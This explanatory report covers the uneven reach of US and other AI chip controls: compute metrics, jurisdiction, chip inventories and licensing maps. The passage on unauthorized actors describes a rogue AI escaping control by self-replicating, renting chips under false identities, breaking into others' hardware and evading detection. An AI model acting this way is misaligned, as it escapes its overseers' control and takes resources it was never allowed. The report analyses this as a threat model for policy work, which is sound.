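# Uneven global coverage of AI compute controls and data centers outside them

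## What compute controls are and what an assessment of their reach must show

Compute controls are rules on who may buy, move, rent or run the chips that provide computing power ("compute") for modern AI systems. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022 and has widened the restrictions several times. Some other governments, including Malaysia's, have added their own permit rules. Coverage is uneven, so the same chip may need a US license for export to Johor, Malaysia, but not to Frankfurt. Anyone assessing how much protection the controls give therefore has to find out which chips they cover and whom they restrict.

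These chips are AI accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples are Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend.

### Why governments aim at chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to govern than the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and nobody can recall the copies. A chip is a physical object that its holder can unplug, and any capacity one party is using is unavailable to others. Chips are also countable and have published specifications, and training a large model takes thousands of them, in buildings whose power and cooling equipment is hard to hide.

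The chips also come from only a few firms. At the time of the paper, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center GPUs (graphics processors, the most common type of AI accelerator). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricated most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could supply. Chip design has since become slightly less concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* now covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity.

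Sastry and colleagues concede that the case has limits. A satellite image can show a data center but not what runs inside it, and some facilities may be underground or within other industrial sites. Specialized models with dangerous abilities may need very little hardware. They recommend leaving small-scale computing out of governance altogether, so their claim that compute is "governable" applies only to chips in large quantities.

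### Measuring a chip

Adding up different chips takes a common unit, and two are in use. US law uses total processing performance, or TPP. The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

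MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so the speed on a datasheet normally includes the doubling already. The rate must be the one for dense matrices, and if a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

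NVIDIA lists the H100, in its SXM version, at 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 16-bit numbers. A footnote on a datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that such figures assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and that the values without it are half as large. So:

- 8-bit: 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- 16-bit: 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

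Forgetting to halve gives 31,664, which is an easy mistake to make and doubles everything downstream. As a cross-check, Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, equate a cap of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 each. The strictest US category of chip starts at a TPP of 4,800, so an H100 stands at 3.3 times the line. (A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 can also fall into that category if it packs enough performance into each square millimeter.)

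Researchers who count the world's chips mostly prefer the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Dividing TPP by 15,832 usually converts it to H100e, because chips tend to process twice as many numbers when the numbers are half as long. Both units are based on theoretical performance, so a chip with weak software or slow memory will do less work than its H100e figure suggests.

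### Licenses, identity checks and reports

Export licensing is the oldest and strongest of the three types of control. US rules can require a license to export a chip from the United States, reexport it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it between parties within one foreign country. The requirement depends on the chip's performance, the destination, the buyer and the use. A buyer headquartered in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, needs a license for advanced chips wherever it takes delivery. Officials can refuse a license before anything ships. Licensing is less effective after a chip ships, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduces this weakness by requiring a new license for some later changes of use.

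Most people who use AI chips rent them over a network, an arrangement called remote access. The relevant control here is the know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which legally requires a cloud provider to verify who its customers are. The provider is well placed to do this because it opens the account, takes the payment and can end the service. But the duty's effectiveness depends on what the provider must check for. A provider required to look for Chinese ownership will find some Chinese owners, but it has no particular reason to notice a fraud ring with a European mailing address.

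Reporting duties require AI developers, cloud providers or chip owners to tell an authority what computing resources they have or how they are using them. Sastry and colleagues discuss two versions, regular reports of the computing power used to train models and an international registry of AI chips. Reporting does not prevent any activity by itself, but it gives an authority the information it needs to use whatever powers it has. Governments sometimes make reporting a condition of a concession, such as letting an exporter sell without a license if it reports the sale.

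### Three legal hooks

A government needs some legal basis for any of this, and there are three on which it can hang a claim to a chip.

One basis for control is territory: a state may regulate what happens within its borders, whoever owns the equipment. Malaysia did this in 2025, when it introduced a permit requirement for high-performance US chips after smuggling cases came to light, The Decoder reported.

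A state may also claim jurisdiction by nationality, regulating its own companies even when they act abroad. It can then reach a foreign data center through the company that operates it or the company that rents it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how much computing capacity the United States can reach by territory and operator together. They collected 775 data-center projects outside the country and found that US companies operate 48% of them by investment value. Using an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on US soil, they calculated a combined reach of 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76%. The figure is rough because it uses investment value as a proxy for computing capacity, the sample includes planned projects and has limited coverage of China, and no operator could be found for 36% of the value.

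The remaining and most unusual basis for US jurisdiction is technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export regulations to a foreign-made item outside the United States if it is the direct product of specified technology or software. The rule also covers an item produced by a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. A chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia can therefore be subject to US law even if it never enters the United States. The exporter must separately determine whether the shipment needs a license, based on the chip's classification, destination, end use and end user.

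Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from control. Several governments may have a claim on the same building, but each government's ability to compel compliance depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states involved.

### One data center, three nationalities

In the Malaysian state of Johor, the different grounds for applying compute controls quickly overlap. Oracle, a US cloud company, leases data-center space in the region from DayOne, a developer formerly called GDS International. According to *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025), industry observers widely believe most of Oracle's AI chip capacity in Southeast Asia goes to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok.

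On that account, the chips are in Malaysia, in a building provided by another firm. Oracle, an American company, owns them, and ByteDance, a Chinese company, uses them. Malaysia can claim jurisdiction because the chips are on its territory. The United States can claim jurisdiction over Oracle because it is an American company, and over the chips because they rely on US technology. China can claim jurisdiction over ByteDance. These claims need not conflict. In November 2026, Malaysia's government said that data centers there must comply with the US chip rules, as reported in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

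These chips could correctly be listed under Malaysia in an inventory by location, the United States in one by owner, or China in one by user. The estimate of Chinese holdings in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent offshore, and Epoch AI keeps a separate dataset of users. Sometimes the location, owner or user is unknown. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates the capacity of a single campus in Johor at 584,000 H100e, based partly on satellite and drone images, but the owner of the chips is unknown.

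### Whom the controls are meant to stop

An unauthorized actor is anyone the controls are meant to keep away from large computing capacity, whether or not they are on a sanctions list. Three types of unauthorized actor behave differently enough that they need to be considered separately.

The state-backed company is the type that US export rules target. It has money, engineers and a home government that wants it to succeed, but it is at a disadvantage because license rules depend on where a company is headquartered.

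A private group with money but no license, such as a criminal organization, has no government backing. It may also have no connection to any restricted country, in which case rules based on headquarters location do not cover it.

Another case is an AI system acting against its developer's wishes, usually called *rogue AI*. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) defines this as AI that has escaped human control and is pursuing goals of its own. Such a system would need hardware to keep running. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides autonomous replication into earning money, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to countermeasures. It notes that models can already set up cloud servers and copy out their own weights under simple security arrangements. A rogue AI might rent chips under a false identity, break into someone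 else's, or keep using its developer's. Chip controls are poorly suited to the last case, because the developer bought those chips lawfully and passed every check.

Uncovered capacity means the chips that a given actor could use without any authority having both the information and the legal power to stop it. An authority that backs the actor does not count. For the state-backed company, uncovered capacity consists of chips made or already installed at home, smuggled chips, and rentals abroad that escape the license rules. For the private group, it is most of the rental market wherever providers check only customers' nationality, plus any chips for sale second-hand. For the AI system, it is every chip the system could use before somebody noticed. Sastry and colleagues point out that the holder of a chip can easily expel an intruder after detecting the intrusion, so the AI system's uncovered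 capacity depends almost entirely on detection.

Take one H100 in a US-owned data center in Johor, and let each of the three try to use it.

| Actor | Information | Legal power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed Chinese company renting a large block of chips | Provider must check for Chinese ownership | US license requirement | Covered |
| Criminal group renting through a shell company with no Chinese tie | The ownership check finds nothing | Local criminal law, if the police knew | Uncovered |
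| AI system on an account opened under a false identity | None until someone spots the activity | Provider could close the account | Uncovered until detection |

The chip, the building and the owner are the same in every row. The company in the top row is covered only if its rental is large enough. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US license requirement for remote access applies above 12 million TPP, which works out to about 758 H100s. If the company fooled the provider with a shell company, the chip would also be uncovered in practice, whatever the law provides.

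### The denial test

Controls deny an actor the compute it needs only if the uncovered capacity it can reach is smaller than that need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 10 million H100e and the controls cover 95% of the stock against some actor, leaving 500,000 H100e uncovered. If the actor needs 20,000 and can reach 2% of the uncovered stock, it has 10,000 and the controls hold. If it can reach 5%, it has 25,000 and they fail. Coverage is 95% in both cases, so a coverage percentage alone cannot show whether the controls work.

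Computing needs vary even more than the controls' reach. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training and deploying advanced models typically took tens of thousands of advanced chips. *Small models, big threats* (2026) simulated the computing needs of several harmful campaigns that use small AI models. A cluster of ten V100s, an older Nvidia chip outside the export controls, exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign considered, and a buyer could assemble one from eBay for thousands of dollars. The paper adds that nobody has fully shown that models of that size are good enough, but it predicts that the requirements will fall. If small models do suffice, no plausible extension of chip controls would pass the denial test for those campaigns, though the controls might still pass it for a company trying to train a frontier model. Where the controls fail the test, they may still make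 computing power more expensive or slower to get, which can be useful but falls short of denial.

To run the test, an assessor first counts the world's AI chips by location, owner and user. The assessor then checks which chips the license, rental and reporting rules apply to, and what control over chip manufacturing adds. The next step is to allow for China's own production, chips exported before the rules applied, and diverted chips, including undetected ones. Finally, the assessor compares the compute each actor can still access with what that actor needs. The comparison indicates which gaps are worth closing.

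## Counting AI chips by location, owner and user

Public figures for the world's AI chips are estimates, because nobody has counted the chips directly and chip companies rarely disclose exact sales. Most of the estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, which infers how many chips manufacturers have sold, divides those chips among the buyers, and separately searches for the data centers that house them. Each approach leaves out something that matters for the denial test.

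### Counting from sales

The sales estimate starts from revenue. AMD disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the price of one of its main models, the MI300X, at $10,000 to $15,000. At those prices, $5 billion in sales of the MI300X alone would amount to between 333,000 and 500,000 chips. The actual calculation splits the revenue among several models and runs many simulations with different prices, but most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales data still span a factor of about two.

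The method works best for Nvidia, which reports the most, and worst for Amazon, which has its Trainium chips made for its own data centers. For Amazon, You and colleagues start from two large campuses built for the AI developer Anthropic, which together had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. They judge this to be roughly half of all Trainium2 chips, so they estimate a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

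A sales total has the widest coverage of the three counts, but it doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch AI's total includes only five designers, so it leaves out chips from smaller designers and those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Retired chips stay in the total, although this matters little while the stock is growing so fast.

A larger problem is that a sold chip may still be in a crate or at a server factory. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

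### Dividing the chips among owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data estimates who bought the chips by combining Nvidia's remarks to investors, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. For example, analysts put Meta at about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-center products brought in 88% of that revenue, so Meta's share of data-center sales was 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11%. Meta's capital spending grew so quickly in 2025 that an unchanged 11% share would have meant a smaller proportion of that spending going to Nvidia. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%. The adjustment is sensible, but it rests on judgment rather than purchase records.

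The largest cloud and data-center companies, often called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Another Epoch AI post put their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so a revision can move the figure by several points. Google held the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total.

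This concentration helps regulators, because rules that bind five American companies cover most of the world's AI chips, wherever the chips are. Chinese companies owned a further 1.16 million H100e. Everyone else, from Elon Musk's xAI to small cloud firms, owned the remaining 4.6 million or so H100e, about 23% of the total.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where the chips are, and it lists rented chips under the cloud company, regardless of who rents them.

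### Finding the buildings

Chip locations come from a census of data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center database describes how researchers find candidate sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, then count the cooling units. The number and size of these units indicate how much heat the building can remove, and so how much computing equipment it can hold. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and their model estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost the same as the figure implied by a permit for the building.

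A data center's power capacity can be used to estimate how many chips it holds. A site in Norway run by CoreWeave, an American cloud company, has 42 megawatts for computing equipment. An Nvidia B200 chip uses about 2.09 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so the site can power about 20,100 of them. Each B200 is equivalent to about 2.53 H100s, so Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists the site at 50,773 H100 equivalents (H100e).

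That figure is approximate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and it usually has to guess the chip type from what the owner was buying at the time.

The census is also incomplete, covering an estimated 46% of the world's running AI capacity on 3 December 2026 (90% interval 30% to 79%). Most of the sites it covers are in the United States. Data centers under 100 MW are often missed, and some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

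The three counts also share data. The sales estimate for Amazon and the ownership estimate for xAI both rely on the census, and the census uses the ownership data to guess which chips a building contains. Agreement between the counts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated counts would be.

### The world total

*Largest AI Data Center*, a June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, puts the world's capacity at 20.2 million H100e on 31 March 2026. Globaia's copy of the census lists 13.9 million H100e at 86 sites at the start of September. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page puts those sites at 44% of world capacity, which implies a total of about 32 million H100e.

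Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, fitted a trend to quarterly sales and found that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. As a check, five months of such growth would turn 20.2 million into 20.2 × 3.3^(5/12), or about 33 million. The match is partly built in, because Epoch AI measures coverage against its own sales data.

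The two estimates diverge for early December 2026. The trend gives about 45 million H100e. The census, as summarized in Epoch AI's *Data centers*, has grown to 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of power for computing equipment. At September's ratio of chips to power, that is about 16.5 million H100e, which implies a world total of about 36 million at 46% coverage. The total is therefore probably between 36 and 45 million, and the figure of 20 million from the end of 2025 is now too low by about half. But the estimates of ownership and use stop at the end of 2025, so they have to be compared with the 20 million.

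The unit of counting can also be ambiguous. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a New York Times article from July 2026 that refers to about 20 million AI "chips", which could mean physical chips or H100 equivalents (H100e). One B200 is a single chip but about 2.5 H100e, so the two readings differ considerably.

### Why China has 15% in one count and 5% in another

In May 2025, Epoch AI's older database of GPU clusters showed the United States with about three-quarters of known cluster performance and China with 15%. Policy writers still use these figures, and a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper cites the US figure in its introduction. Yet by the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned only 1.16 million of roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, just under 6%.

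Some of the gap is due to the different dates. Chinese companies had about 244,000 H100e at the start of 2024, so their holdings grew almost fivefold in two years, but the world's stock grew faster. If both grew steadily, Chinese companies owned about 0.7 million of 10 million H100e in May 2025, or 7%, so the dates account for only about one percentage point of the gap.

Uneven coverage probably explains most of the remaining difference. Suppose 0.7 million H100e were in China in May 2025 and 9.3 million elsewhere, and a database had found 47% of the Chinese capacity but only 20% of the remainder (both rates are invented). It would then list 0.33 million H100e in China and 1.86 million elsewhere, giving China a 15% share. Something like this seems to have happened in Epoch AI's database, in which TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* counts 230 Chinese clusters and 187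 American ones.

The shares also depend on which entries are counted. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* counts only the 482 existing clusters with confirmed locations and performance data, and puts the United States at 77.6% and China at 10.8%.

Epoch AI's newer census has the opposite bias. Only three of the 86 sites it listed in September 2026 were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of what researchers can verify from open sources. Neither database is a good basis for estimating China's share of the world's chips.

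Counting chips by owner instead of location makes little difference for China, since most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China. The two figures still differ slightly because smuggled chips may appear in a list of clusters but are absent from the ownership estimate. The difference is much larger for the United States. The five hyperscalers alone own 71% of the world's capacity, but only 54% of it is in the United States, according to the outside estimate that Richardson and colleagues used.

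A third figure for China's share, about 11%, comes from measuring power in gigawatts. Chinese data centers get less computing out of each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, which is about 480 H100e per megawatt. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 1,180 per megawatt. A power-based share is useful for questions about electricity, but it overstates how much AI work China can do.

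For the denial test, the ownership figure is the best starting point for counting the chips available to the state-backed Chinese company. Smuggled chips and offshore rentals are added separately.

### A ranking with more chips than the world had

TRG Datacenters published a ranking of countries by AI computing power in 2025, and others have repeated it, including the chart site Voronoi (2025). It lists the United States at 39.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e), the United Arab Emirates at 23.1 million and China at 400,000. The figures for the ten countries listed add up to about 79 million, roughly four times all the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

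TRG Datacenters names Epoch AI's cluster database as its source. That database includes planned sites, which Epoch AI labels as planned. Adding up the largest of these entries shows what went wrong:

| Country | TRG Datacenters' total (million H100e) | Of which planned, at least |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 |
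| France | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| China | 0.4 | none among the largest entries |

About half of the American total is one rumored Meta campus, which Epoch AI rated "Unlikely". Nearly all of the Emirati total comes from two entries, a 5 GW campus planned for 2030 and a 1 GW project planned for 2029. The smaller project is part of the larger campus, so the total counts it twice. South Korea came fourth because of a single proposal. China came seventh largely because the ranking compared its existing clusters with other countries' plans.

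A reader could have caught the error without opening the database. TRG Datacenters lists the United Arab Emirates as having about 188,000 chips, with computing power equal to 23.1 million H100s. Each chip would have to equal 123 H100s, but a B200 equals only about two and a half.

### Capacity by region

Regional totals are much less reliable than the world total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a background paper to a scenario about European AI policy, puts Europe at roughly 5% of the world's capacity, based on a list of known and announced sites of at least 10 MW. For the Gulf states, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, the paper gives only the capacity that companies and governments have announced, which totals almost 24 GW. By comparison, the world had about 30 GW in operation at the start of 2026.

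Some researchers count host countries instead of chips. *Global Data Center Distribution by Region and Operator* repeats a finding that only 32 countries have specialized AI data centers, but doesn't name the original study. This kind of count can show which governments have AI chips on their territory to regulate, but it gives a country with one small cluster the same weight as the United States. It also has to be combined with a count of who runs the facilities, such as the one by Richardson and colleagues.

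| Region | Capacity at the end of 2025 | Basis | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11–15 million H100e | 54–75% of chips sold, by location | Moderate; the higher share covers known clusters only |
| China | About 1.2 million H100e | Chips owned by Chinese companies | Moderate; leaves out smuggled chips and offshore rentals |
| Europe | About 1 million H100e | Europe 2031's 5% share | Fairly weak; an assumption checked against a list of sites |
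| Gulf | No sound total | 8.5 GW announced in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Weak; plans only |
| Southeast Asia | At least 0.6 million H100e (2026) | One campus in Johor, Malaysia | Fair for the campus, weak for the region |
| India | No sound total | 5 GW announced | Weak; plans only |
| Rest of the world | No sound total | Scattered sites, such as one of 46,000 H100e in Melbourne | Weak |

Subtracting the other shares from the world total gives a rough figure for the last four rows combined. If the United States had 75% of the world's capacity, China 6% and Europe 5%, then 14% was left, or 2.8 million H100e. If the United States had only 54%, the remainder rises to 35%, or 7 million. Europe 2031 projects that these regions will reach only around 11% by the end of the decade, which supports the lower figure. The uncertainty of about 4 million H100e is still a serious problem for an assessor,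 because it concerns the countries whose rules and public records are hardest to check.

### Who is using the chips

In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e. The chips stayed in the same building under the same owner, so counting chips by location or owner would not show the change of user.

Epoch AI has tried to count users directly, but only the largest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025:

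- OpenAI: 1.74 million H100e
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million
- Anthropic: 1.19 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.00 million
- SpaceXAI (formerly xAI): 0.62 million

The figure for OpenAI has the firmest basis because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 GW of power. DeepMind's 90% interval is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders can only guess how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. These estimates overlap with the ownership figures, so adding the two would count many chips twice. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this by leaving out tenants where it has already counted the operator.

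Together the five laboratories used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total if 16 million were running at the time. There is no public count of who used the other 9.9 million. Some of that capacity ran in-house products, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements at Meta and Google. Cloud companies rented out another part, but neither its size nor its customers are public. Even for the sites in the census, the user is often a guess. The census has a confirmed owner and a street address for CoreWeave's Norwegian data center, but it lists the user as OpenAI and marks that as speculative.

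An actor renting 20,000 H100e would use 0.2% of those 9.9 million, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate for any one of the five laboratories. The rental would not change the sales total, the owner's name or the satellite image. The cloud provider's customer records would include the account, but only under whatever identity the provider had accepted.

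## Checking which countries need a license to receive advanced chips

Whether a shipment of chips needs a US license depends on the chip, its destination, where the buyer is headquartered and whether any exceptions apply. An assessor can check these in that order.

### Reading the map

The check starts with the chip's class. US regulations put advanced AI chips in class 3A090 and the computers that contain them in 4A090. An H100 is well inside the strictest part of 3A090, which begins at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, but the older V100 is outside the class. It performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 2,000 TPP, and measures 815 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.5 TPP per square millimeter. At that performance, the class begins at a density of 3.2. The AI chip rules therefore don't restrict V100s anywhere, although sanctions may still stop a shipment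 to a country such as Iran.

The next step is to check the destination. The regulations sort countries into groups, three of which matter here: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes). China is in all three. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in D:4, so chips for the huge data center campuses planned there will need licenses. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are in none of these groups but also need licenses.

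Whether a license is needed also depends on where the buyer is headquartered. A company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country needs a license wherever it takes delivery. A company with a US parent needs no license in the five additional countries, provided that the exporter reports the shipment, but it still needs one in the Gulf.

An exporter must also check the buyer against the Entity List, which names individual companies that need a license for US goods. A subsidiary with a different name can be hard to catch this way. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It soon suspended the change, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. The suspension matters less for AI chips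 because the headquarters test already covers the subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but it leaves a gap for subsidiaries of listed companies from countries outside D:5.

License exceptions rarely help a buyer of data-center chips. The two main ones, NAC and ACA, cover weaker chips and powerful ones that their makers don't design or market for data centers, such as some gaming cards, so neither covers an H100. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) also requires a written purchase order for most shipments under these exceptions, and makes neither available for embargoed and sanctioned countries such as Russia.

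### From one country to three groups

In October 2022, the license requirement covered only China. It was extended to Macau a few months later. The US government wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese military planning, weapons design and surveillance, according to the official reasons quoted in *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*.

A chip needed a license if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data rate mattered because training a large model spreads the work over many chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, then its standard data-center chip, needed a license because it had a TPP of 4,992 and a data rate of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes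 per second, and sold it legally in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the data-transfer condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself. The rule also added the density test, under which a chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the strictest category if it reaches 5.92 TPP per square millimeter. Without this test, a manufacturer could have split one large chip into several small ones, each below 4,800.

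The same rule extended the license requirement to the D:1, D:4 and D:5 groups, except for a few countries, such as Israel, that also belong to a group of US partners. It also introduced the headquarters test, because a Chinese company could otherwise have received chips through a subsidiary in a country without a license requirement. *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes a parallel expansion of the controls on chipmaking equipment to more countries.

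### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration published a rule that would have put the whole world on the map. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license for advanced chips to every destination and then relaxed the requirement according to three tiers:

- **Close allies.** Eighteen partners, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could receive chips without a limit.
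- **Most other countries.** More than 120 countries, including India, Malaysia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, could receive chips up to a national cap.
- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau.** China and the rest of this tier stayed locked out.

The cap for each country was 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that a single campus in Johor has 584,000 H100e, almost 12 times as much.

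That comparison makes the cap look tighter than it was, because several kinds of shipment did not count toward it. A buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, under an exception for small orders. Companies that met security standards could apply for a separate authorization. An American company with the broadest authorization could build in most of the capped countries, but it had to keep at least half of its AI computing capacity in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier. A large American operator might therefore have been able to build the Johor campus legally, though a Malaysian company would have needed its own authorization.

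The rule also controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system) of the most advanced closed models. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, Gayed (2026) calls the rule central planning and argues that it drove allied governments toward suppliers outside the United States. This is hard to verify because the caps never took effect.

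In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It objected that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-tier. Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

The text of the rule remained on the books, however, and the law firm says it was unclear afterwards which parts were still valid. In the same period, a dispute arose over the headquarters test. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that companies with a Chinese parent need a license wherever they are located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses during an 18-month gap in enforcement, but Trump administration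 officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. A chip delivered to a Chinese subsidiary abroad in 2025 may therefore have arrived without a license review, whatever the written rule required.

### The map since November 2026

The current rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement, the country caps and the controls on model weights. It restores the earlier license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and adds the five new countries, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule also addresses large-scale remote access and chip manufacturing.

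Here is how the successive maps would treat a local company in each country that wanted to buy H100s:

| Destination | October 2022 | October 2023 | January 2025 (never enforced) | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No license | No license | No cap | No license |
| India | No license | No license | National cap | No license |
| Malaysia | No license | No license | National cap | License |
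| United Arab Emirates | No license | License | National cap | License |
| China | License | License | License | License |

India benefited most from the repeal. Malaysia now faces a license requirement instead of a cap that nobody enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of license applications for some chips going to China, so refusal is no longer nearly certain for every chip.

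In the five new countries, the exemption covers chips going to a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. The exporter has to report these shipments, and according to Gayed, monthly reporting starts on December 1, 2026. The Commerce Department learns about the exempt chips this way but doesn't approve each delivery.

The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Individual foreign companies could be added to the Entity List or face temporary export bans.

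Commerce issued the rule as an interim final rule, which let it act without the usual advance notice and comment (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so details may still change. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than Commerce, were the main authors, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

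### Three shipments

Suppose three companies each order 1,000 H100s from a server maker in Taiwan. One is a Malaysian firm in Johor, one is a US hyperscaler with a data center nearby, and one is a German cloud company in Frankfurt. None of the chips would enter the United States, but the foreign direct product rule still applies because the November rule kept that rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips.

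| Check | Malaysian firm, Johor | US hyperscaler, Johor | German firm, Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| Destination | On the list | On the list | Not on the list |
| Headquarters | Malaysia: no change | United States: exempt | Germany: no change |
| Exception | None fits | None needed | None needed |
| Result | License | No license, but a report | No license |

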